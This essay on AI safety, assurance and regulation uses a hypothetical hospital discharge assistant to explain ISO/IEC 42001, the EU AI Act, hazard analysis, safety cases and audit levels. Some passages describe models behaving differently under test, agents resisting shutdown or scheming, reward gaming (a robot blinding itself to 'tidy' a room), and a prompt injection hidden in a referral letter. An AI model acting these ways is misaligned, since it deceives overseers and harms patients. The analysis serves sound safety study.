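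The documents describe strengths at Meridian, such as an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances. But Meridian does not monitor how its AI models perform once the robots are in service. Its statement of applicability lists some controls as implemented, although no operational evidence supports this. Meridian also left its communication network out of the management system's scope, even though that network carries the robots' stop commands.

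The data are invented, so the two percentages illustrate a gap but cannot measure how common it is among real companies. Surve and colleagues wrote the documents, designed the scoring and chose the cut-off for "high". When they calculated assurance in four other ways, the share of conforming answers with high assurance ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. They did not test whether independent assessors would give the same scores. A low score can mean that evidence is missing rather than that a control fails, and a high score does not show that the robots are safe.

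Meridian would not get a certificate with these results. Seven of its answers were major nonconformities, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to verify that the client has corrected those before granting one. Correcting them would still leave 94 answers that conform to the standard without reaching high assurance, and an auditor could not require Meridian to improve those.

### The EU's rules for particular systems

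The EU AI Act approaches the problem from the other end. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, and whether a system belongs in that group depends mainly on its intended purpose. Examples in European Commission's *AI Act* include AI safety components for robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that decides who can get a loan. (Article 55 deals separately with the most capable general-purpose models.)

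Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the law as amended, confirms that the law covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The hospital's supplier would have these duties if it sold the assistant in the EU and the assistant counted as high-risk, perhaps because the law treated it as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

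Article 9 requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. For the assistant, the company would have to examine the risks of wrong doses and missing medicines, not just show that it has a procedure for examining risks.

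Article 43 requires a conformity assessment to establish that the particular system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For many of the listed uses, providers can carry out the assessment themselves. Products that already need an outside assessor under other EU laws go through that process. If the provider substantially modifies the system, the system needs a new assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, can stay valid even if an organisation replaces every model it uses, provided the management system handles the changes properly.

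The contrast is only partial, because Article 17 also concerns how the provider is organised. It requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and assigned responsibilities. Its purpose is to make sure that the provider's high-risk systems comply with the Act, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 has more freedom to choose what its management system is for. Autischer and colleagues note that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

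Providers have more time to prepare for the high-risk rules because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

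One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These are European standards recognised in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

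That standard is EN 18286:2026. It was released in the summer, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, Dr. Datenschutz's German guide to both standards. But the presumption of conformity depends on the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which the Commission announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The assistant's supplier could now use EN 18286 to show that its quality management meets Article 17. It has no harmonised standard to follow for the assistant's accuracy or the clinician's oversight of it, so it would have to decide for itself what evidence is enough for those.

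## Safety: what it takes for an AI system to be safe

The assistant's supplier cannot decide what evidence of accuracy is enough until somebody has worked out how accurate the assistant needs to be. Safety engineers determine this by starting from the harm they want to prevent and working back to a requirement the machine must meet.

The method depends on the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under that definition, the assistant is safe only if the remaining risk is tolerable, however well it performs on average and however carefully it was designed.

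### From a hazard to a safety requirement

The analysis begins with the hazard, which in the hospital is a seriously harmful error that the clinician misses. The next step is to judge its severity. Khlaaf uses four categories, based partly on a US military standard, ranging from "minor", for an injury or error with no long-term harm, to "catastrophic", which includes death and permanent total disability. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner could be catastrophic. Leaving out a skin cream would usually be minor and wouldn't count toward the board's limit.

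Likelihood needs a unit as well as a number. At the rates assumed at the start, one list in 10,000 leaves the hospital with a serious error. That is too rare for Khlaaf's "occasional" band, which begins at one in a thousand, but it still means 20 patients a year. For the same hospital, a risk table that gives the rate per list will look more reassuring than one that gives the number of patients per year.

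The next step is to set the tolerable rate. If the board's limit refers to the long-run average, the board has already set this rate at one missed error in 100,000 lists. The hospital now has to divide the work of meeting that limit between the assistant and the clinicians. In the bad winter quarter imagined earlier, clinicians caught about 93% of the planted errors. If managers plan on 90% to leave some margin, no more than one draft in 10,000 may contain a serious error.

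This figure is a safety requirement, which states what a system must do, or must never do, for the risk to stay tolerable. It is ten times stricter than the assistant's assumed error rate of one serious error in 1,000 drafts.

The numbers behind the requirement are of different kinds:

| Number | Kind | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed errors a year | Value judgement | A different view of what the hospital owes its patients |
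| 200,000 drafts a year | Count | More or fewer discharges |
| 1 missed error in 100,000 drafts | Arithmetic | A change in the limit or the count |
| Clinicians catch 90% of serious errors | Assumption that needs evidence | A study of how well clinicians check |
| 1 serious error in 10,000 drafts | Arithmetic | A change in any of the others |

The last number is calculated from a judgement and an assumption, so it is only as sound as they are. If the supplier complains that one in 10,000 is too strict, the hospital needs to know whether the supplier disputes the board's values or the assumption about the clinicians.

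The board's wording also affects the required error rate. Suppose it meant that three or more errors should be missed in no more than one year in 20, which would be another value judgement. If errors occur independently, the average would have to fall to about 0.8 missed errors a year, and the assistant could make a serious error in only about one draft in 24,000.

Once it has a requirement, the hospital can look for ways to reduce the risk. Engineers rate a protective function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For the clinician's check, this is one in ten. The hospital could add software that blocks any dose outside the normal range. If the software stopped half of the serious errors, and its failures were independent of the clinicians', the hospital would meet the limit even if the assistant made one serious error in 5,000 drafts. The software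 would help much less if it mostly stopped overdoses that clinicians would have noticed anyway.

The software could also create a hazard, because clinicians who often see it block a correct dose will learn to override it. Khlaaf therefore has assessors recalculate the risk after each set of measures and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

These calculations are harder to trust for AI than for a valve. Valves wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, so the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because designers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that assessors struggle to set a tolerable risk for such systems because they cannot put numbers on failures that nobody has seen.

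So a rate of one in 10,000 would be an average over the notes the assistant happened to receive, and it could hide a group of patients for whom the assistant is wrong every time. Singhal (2026) adds in *The Conscience Fallacy* that all copies of a model share its defects, so one flaw can affect every deployment at once. Two hundred doctors writing their own lists would at least make different mistakes.

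### Operational design domains

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that can drive itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so its makers have to say which roads and what weather they built it for.

Khlaaf proposes the same discipline for AI in general. Assessors would describe the area of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the characteristics (such as race or disability) that could put some people at greater risk, and the assets that need protection. They would then look for hazards in combinations of these. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that may work well for some patients but miss cancers in others because its training data included too few people with darker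 skin.

For the discharge assistant, the domain might be limited to adult patients with notes in English, a named version of the model, and clinicians who have at least three minutes for each list. Children would be outside it because their doses often depend on weight, so a low error rate among adults would be poor evidence of the error rate among children. The hospital would also have to ensure that the assistant refuses to draft a list for a child, or that staff know not to ask for one.

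Conditions can change without the hospital deciding anything. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a supplier may update a language model, and whoever runs the system built on it has no control over this. The prompts, tools and working practices around a model also strongly affect its behaviour. A new template for patients' notes might therefore change the system's behaviour as much as a new model would.

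Participants at a workshop for the US National Science Foundation offered several definitions of safety but agreed that it depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill in the home of someone who needs help to walk could put that person in hospital.

Anyone who calls an AI system safe should therefore be able to say which system they mean, what people will use it for and where. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying "generic" vehicles. General-purpose AI models are hard to assess this way because their developers sell them for almost any task. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately, which is slow but avoids the impossible job of assessing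 every use at once.

### Doing what people intended and doing no harm

Khlaaf also argues that AI researchers often confuse a system that does what people intended with one that does no harm. Engineers use separate requirements for the two. A system requirement states what the people who want the system need it to do. A safety requirement comes from asking what harm the system could cause, even when it works exactly as specified.

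Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other, since a car could always reach the correct lane by cutting in front of lorries, or could never change lanes and so miss its turn.

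What people want from a system depends on their values, so Khlaaf classifies alignment with human values as a system requirement. On this view, a developer who shows that a model is aligned has shown that it works as intended, but still has to look for the harm it could do. Khlaaf argues that alignment should not even count as part of safety.

The discharge assistant shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the hospital intends each draft to match the patient's notes. A specialist halved one patient's dose last week, but nobody has entered the letter in the notes. The assistant copies the old dose, and the clinician checks it against the notes and confirms it. Both have done what the hospital intended, but the patient goes home with twice the right dose. In a hazard analysis, the hospital would look for ways the notes themselves could be wrong, and might then decide that no list goes out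 while a specialist's letter is waiting to be entered.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "alignment" more broadly, to include systems that achieve their objective but do damage along the way. It also gives the example of a robot that "achieves" a tidy room by disabling its own vision so it cannot find any mess. Researchers who study such failures are already looking for hazards, even if they call their work alignment.

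Alignment researchers have a stronger reply, which concerns systems much more capable than the discharge assistant. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote two versions. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, fears that people will build autonomous agents far more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with ours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped found the field, warns that if a system's assigned objectives fail to capture what people really want, its incentives will probably conflict catastrophically with what they want.

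Safety engineers usually assume that a machine, such as a boiler, will not work against the protective measures around it. A capable AI agent might, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. The protective measures could then all fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would badly underestimate the chance of this. The main hazard in such a system would be its aims, and changing them would be the most direct way to reduce the risk.

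Experts disagree about how near such systems are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant areas. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

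A milder version of the problem could appear even in the hospital. Suppose the supplier trains the model to produce drafts that clinicians accept. The training would reward correct lists, but also wrong lists that look right. The model might then make fewer errors, but clinicians might miss a larger share of them.

This reply seems to me too strong for Khlaaf's exclusion of alignment from safety.

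A system's aims can cause harm, so a hazard analysis of a capable agent has to include them. But alignment alone would not make a system safe. A perfectly aligned assistant would still copy the old dose if nobody had entered the specialist's letter.

### What "AI safety" covers

People also disagree about what AI safety research covers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Other researchers mean alignment by the term, and some mean only the prevention of catastrophes such as human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. The broadest usage includes harm that people cause deliberately with AI.

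Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack. They reject two narrower definitions, one that covers only catastrophic risks from future systems and another that treats the field as a branch of safety engineering.

They argue, in part, that the narrower definitions separate work that belongs together. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. An engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, a question many people regard as central to the field.

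Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a broad definition would reduce harm, because funders and policymakers could judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. One objection is that work on catastrophes might lose money and attention. They reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not, but offer no estimate.

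The argument about definitions is more convincing than the prediction. Funders can use a broad definition and still favour whatever is fashionable, and a specialist group can sometimes make progress because it ignores everything else. Even the broad definition leaves out work on whether a powerful institution has the right to use AI at all, or on how AI could improve people's lives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe AI system broadly, as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. But it concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose AI and drops several topics from the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement other assessments that cover them.

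"Unlikely to cause harm" is a weaker test than the engineers' definition. At the original rates, the discharge assistant was unlikely to harm any particular patient, but it let through ten times as many serious errors as the board would tolerate.

### Safety and security

Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work stops a system from harming the world around it, while security work stops attackers or hostile conditions from harming the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* separates them by intent, so that safety deals with accidents and security with attacks. The two approaches usually agree, but they can differ when a fraudster uses a chatbot, without hacking it, to write convincing letters to pensioners. Khlaaf's definition makes this a safety problem because the harm goes outwards, but the harm is not accidental, and nobody has attacked the chatbot.

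An example in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* shows why the distinction affects technical work. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so Bob can tell if noise has garbled it. An attacker can defeat this by changing the message and calculating a new checksum to match. To stop the attacker, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

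Qi and colleagues describe the same difference mathematically. To protect against accidents, designers try to minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss across all situations, weighted by how likely each one is. To protect against an attacker, they try to minimise the largest loss the attacker could cause. A fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it.

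In the hospital, someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter telling the assistant to leave out a blood thinner. A test on 100,000 ordinary drafts might not include such a letter, so the assistant could meet its requirement of at most one serious error in 10,000 drafts and still follow the instruction whenever it appeared.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* argues for keeping the two terms separate so that researchers choose suitable methods and funders know what they are paying for. It criticises the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for including malicious use under safety. Qi and colleagues are less concerned with the labels, but want anyone managing AI risk to pursue both safety and security explicitly, because one can easily be overlooked when attention is on the other.

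Qi and colleagues give examples of safety work that neglected security. Makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In one technical report on a large language model, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five dealt with the security of AI. A team that thinks only about determined attackers may make the opposite mistake and reject a simple measure because an expert could get round it, even though it would have prevented many accidents.

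There can also be diplomatic reasons to distinguish safety from security. The United States often found it easier to share techniques for nuclear safety than for nuclear security, because sharing security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to be clear about which they meant, particularly with Chinese and Russian counterparts, whose languages use a single word for both.

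The approach of Qi and colleagues makes sense for the hospital. Its staff could analyse accidents and attacks separately, with different experts, and then compare both sets of results with the same list of harms to patients.

Singhal uses "security" in another sense, for the enforcement of a boundary that a system's owner has drawn. On this basis Singhal argues that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies make "the model secure, not the system safe". The companies choose their own thresholds and mostly examine the model and the safeguards immediately around it, whereas safety depends on what society will tolerate from the whole system in use. (The British government made a change of emphasis explicit in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.)

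The criticism of self-chosen thresholds also applies to the hospital, because its board set its own limit. But Singhal defines security so broadly that almost any enforced rule would fit. Singhal also accepts that these safeguards can reduce real risks, for example by keeping a model away from dangerous tools.

### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Singhal's argument draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of a whole system and never of one component. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and advises engineers to identify hazards at the level of the system, including the institutions that govern it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that people in safety-critical work may do better with simpler models built for the job.

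A model's own score can be misleading when the mix of errors changes. Suppose the assistant meets its requirement and makes 20 serious errors a year. Eighteen are overdoses, of which clinicians catch 95%, and two are missing drugs, of which they catch 45%, because omissions are harder to notice. Overall they catch 90%, and on average two errors a year get through.

The supplier then releases a better model. It makes only ten serious errors a year, but two are overdoses and eight are missing drugs. The number that get through is now

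2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.55 = 4.5

After the update, the number of patients who go home with a serious error more than doubled, even though the model's error rate halved. Anyone who tested only the model would have seen the lower error rate and recommended the update.

The best argument for judging a model separately from the systems built with it is that some models may be incapable of a particular harm in any setting. A model that contains no useful information about making a pathogen will not help anyone make one, whichever company installs it. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot inspect every system that others will build with it, so they need evidence that the model itself is incapable of the harm.

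Even claims that a model cannot do something tend to depend on the system it is part of. A model that cannot carry out a long plan by itself might manage it with memory and access to a computer. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, about whether a model could scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers had no description of the system the case assumed. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", but it did not give full details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

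Some researchers concerned with catastrophic risk already start from the whole system. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers to define everything they plan to deploy, including the supporting infrastructure, and then to specify which outcomes would be unacceptable. It also asks them to justify their assumptions about the setting, such as the claim that nobody can steal the model's weights, before they examine how the AI itself could cause a catastrophe.

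Leveson's principle therefore applies to the judgement that something is safe, but properties of the model itself, such as the discharge assistant's error rate, help people make that judgement. The hospital needs to know both the error rate and what clinicians will do with the drafts, and their behaviour may change as the model improves.

If 200 clinicians share 200,000 drafts a year and one draft in 10,000 contains a serious error, each clinician will see such an error about once in ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. If clinicians grew so used to correct drafts that they caught only half of the serious errors, ten a year would get through, five times the board's limit, even though the model met its requirement exactly. The 1,200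 errors that the hospital plants each year would give each clinician about six to find. Clinicians would need these planted errors most once the assistant became reliable, because they would then have the least other practice.

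## Assurance: how evidence justifies confidence in a claim

The hospital needs an assistant that makes a serious error in no more than one draft in 10,000. Suppose the supplier says its latest version meets that standard. The supplier may be right, but it wants to keep the contract, and the hospital cannot tell from the claim alone whether the supplier has good grounds for it. Assurance is the work of establishing whether the hospital has good reason to rely on such a claim.

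### Measure, evaluate, communicate

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* divides this work into three steps: measuring, evaluating and communicating. Assurers first gather data on how a system performs. They then judge what the data mean for the system's risks and effects, for instance by comparing them with a benchmark in a standard. Finally, they give the result to the people who need it, in a report, on a dashboard or as a certificate.

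In the hospital, pharmacists could run the assistant on 10,000 past cases and count the serious errors. They would then tell the board whether the count met the requirement, which version they tested and on which patients. The count alone would be little use, because most directors would not know whether three serious errors in 10,000 drafts was good or bad.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), an earlier plan from a British government advisory body, explains that assurance includes communication because assurers face two problems. The information problem is how to judge reliable evidence about a system, and the communication problem is how to convey that evidence at the right level. For example, a hospital may have reliable evidence about a system, but if it sends its directors 400 pages of test logs, it hasn't conveyed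 that evidence at a level they can use.

The UK guide also calls for agreed standards, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A senior pharmacist who tries the assistant for a week and likes it can offer only advice. The pharmacist may well be right, but without an agreed standard nobody else can tell what result would have counted as a failure.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

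Accountants have defined the roles in assurance in more detail. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), ISAE 3000 still applies to all such subjects except sustainability, which now has its own standard.

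The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces the text. Its parts fit the hospital like this:

| Part | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing examined | The supplier |
| Subject matter | The thing examined | The assistant's drafts |
| Subject matter information | The result of measuring that thing, which someone presents as a claim | "At most one serious error in 10,000 drafts" |
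| Criteria | The benchmarks for measuring it | What counts as a serious error, and on which patients |
| Practitioner | The assurer | An independent testing firm |
| Evidence | What the assurer uses to reach a conclusion | Test results, records and interviews |
| Intended users | The people who will rely on the conclusion | The hospital's board |
| Report | The written conclusion and its basis | The firm's letter to the board |

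Information can be accurate even when the subject matter it describes is unsafe. In the kind of engagement shown here, the assurer decides whether the supplier's claim is free from material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to the users. If the supplier had claimed one serious error in 500 drafts, and that was true, the assurer could confirm the claim without reservation, and the board would have strong assurance of an error rate that made the assistant far too dangerous to use.

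Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, an assurer must establish that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the users will be able to see them. The assurer must also expect to obtain the evidence needed. If the client restricts the work so tightly that no conclusion would be possible, the assurer must decline unless the law requires the engagement.

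The evidence must then be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Another 10,000 easy cases would increase the quantity but barely improve the quality. The assurer must also consider evidence that contradicts the claim, so a firm that found two bad drafts could not leave them out just because the other results were good.

An accounting firm would need a pharmacist to judge which errors are serious. ISAE 3000 requires the firm to check that its expert is competent and objective, and the firm remains fully responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard's rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

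An assurer who cannot accept a claim in full has three options. A qualified conclusion accepts the claim "except for" some part of it, such as patients on dialysis whose records the supplier did not provide. An adverse conclusion rejects the claim. If there is too little evidence for either, the assurer can disclaim a conclusion, which leaves open whether the assistant is safe.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

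ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the assurer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, saying that the supplier's claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to light to suggest the claim was materially wrong.

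In a limited assurance engagement, the firm might interview the supplier's testers, read their results and ask about anything odd. In a reasonable assurance engagement, it would also study how the supplier produced its figure and do more than ask the responsible staff to check that the safeguards against mistakes exist. It might rerun some of the tests and have its own pharmacist mark the drafts again.

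A busy director could read both limited and reasonable assurance conclusions as "passed". ISAE 3000 guards against this by requiring a limited assurance report to state that the level of assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

Neither level corresponds to a percentage, so "reasonable assurance" that the assistant meets its requirement does not mean 95% confidence. Under the standard, assurers ordinarily cannot quantify the level, and they use professional judgement to decide whether a limited engagement will be meaningful.

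### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long auditors work, what they can see and what they have to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mainly the system's inputs and outputs | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
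| AAL-2 | Months; some of the system's internals, company records and interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
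| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The scale would help readers of an audit mainly by showing which assumptions nobody has tested. At AAL-1 the auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Even at AAL-3 they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

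A higher assurance level means more confidence in the auditors' conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company. Auditors working at AAL-3 could report with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Some recent assessments have reached AAL-1, though this level would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so companies cannot yet buy an audit at either level. They suggested that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large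 investments began soon.

### Who does the checking

In a first-party assessment, the supplier examines its own assistant. In a second-party assessment, the hospital, as the customer, examines it. In a third-party assessment, someone independent of both examines it.

The supplier knows the assistant best but has the strongest reason to judge it leniently. The hospital cares about its own patients, but it may lack the skill to test a language model, and once it has paid for the assistant it may not want to hear bad news. An outside firm has less at stake, but it can judge only what the supplier lets it see, and the supplier often pays its fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the firm may still hope for next year's contract. They want researchers to look for payment models that avoid this problem, and they do not consider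 a company's internal auditors independent enough to replace outside ones.

People often use "evaluated", "audited", "certified" and "accredited" as if they were degrees of the same approval. In fact they apply to different things. In the hospital's case:

- **Evaluation:** pharmacists run the assistant on past cases and measure its error rate.
- **Audit:** an independent examiner compares those tests, and the records behind them, with stated criteria.
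- **Certification:** a third party formally states that something meets a named standard.
- **Accreditation:** another body confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation calls accreditation "checking the checkers". It gives the hospital evidence about the certifier, but no direct evidence about the assistant. The certificate also has to cover what the hospital wants assured, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, not a product.

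In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this checking. According to the UK guide, UKAS cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", because it may also have to review those firms' clients, which would be a conflict of interest. A hospital that hires such a firm will have to judge the firm's competence for itself.

### A safety case for the assistant

Test results do not include the reasoning for why they should persuade anyone, so engineers supply it in a safety case. A safety case contains claims about a system, evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

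Assurance needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A reader can see the test results but not why those results would mean the system poses no risk.

The main claim also needs limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* distinguishes claims that simply assert safety from claims that a system is safe under particular constraints. "The assistant is safe" is the first sort, and nobody could check it. The hospital could instead claim that, for adults with notes in English, clinicians using the current version will miss an average of at most two serious errors a year. Its case might rest on three smaller claims:

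| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| At most one draft in 10,000 contains a serious error | No serious errors in 30,000 past cases | A worse assistant would rarely produce such a long clean run |
| Clinicians catch at least 90% of serious errors | They caught 280 of 300 planted errors in their worst quarter | They cannot tell planted errors from real ones, so they should catch both equally often |
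| The wards use the version that the pharmacy tested | A log of versions, and a lock that blocks updates until the pharmacy has repeated its tests | The old results still apply if nothing relevant has changed |

Together, the first two claims keep the average within the board's limit of two missed errors a year.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) would class this as a "control" argument, because the assistant can cause harm and the hospital relies on something else to contain it. An "inability" argument is that the system cannot cause the harm, and a "trustworthiness" argument is that it could but can be trusted not to. The hospital could not use an inability argument, since any program that writes medication lists can write a wrong one.

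Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. They argue that many published examples justify releasing a system on the grounds that its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence for their safety. A developer should therefore begin the safety case before building the system and keep it up to date until it retires the system. If the hospital had begun its own case before buying the assistant, it would have noticed early that it needed software that saves the original drafts.

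Engineers call a safety case written only to satisfy a reviewer "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and he believes developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good answer for safety cases done well, but anyone whose product launch depends on the conclusion has a motive to collect evidence that supports it, and starting earlier will not remove that motive. The author of a safety case therefore also has to look for reasons it might be wrong.

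### How assurers record doubts

Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

After reviewing 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often lose the reasoning behind them. They propose a standard card that covers who raised the doubt, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team responded. The hospital might fill one in like this:

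- **Who and when:** a ward pharmacist, in March, while the wards were using the current version.
- **What:** all the planted errors are overdoses, and none is a missing drug.
- **Where:** the claim that clinicians catch at least 90% of serious errors.
- **Why:** clinicians find missing drugs harder to notice, so the measured rate may be too high.
- **How:** plant both kinds in realistic proportions and measure again next quarter.
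- **Still open:** clinicians may miss rare kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

The card should also preserve arguments the team rejected, so that a later reviewer can see whether the team had a good reason for rejecting them. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two example systems and left user studies for later, so it is not yet known whether teams that use the cards build safer systems.

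A safety case can succeed even if some doubts about it remain unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tabulates the defeaters (reasons for doubt) for a case about a company called RobotCorp, and treats the unresolved ones as signs of where the case needs more evidence or argument. Many of them would have defeated a case that relied only on the AI's inability to cause harm, but they matter less here because the case also relies on RobotCorp's oversight.

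One of RobotCorp's open doubts is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using AI agents. The table rates this doubt as high and marks it as one that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve. The hospital has the same problem with its clinicians. It can keep measuring how well they check, but cannot prove today how carefully they will read in two years. The board has to know this when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

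Doubts about a safety case can also come from outside the field that produced it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose safety case covers every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker could still get past the check on software updates and change how the car detects objects. A reviewer who asked only about accidents would not raise this possibility, even though it defeats the claim that the car is safe.

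### What a clean run of tests shows

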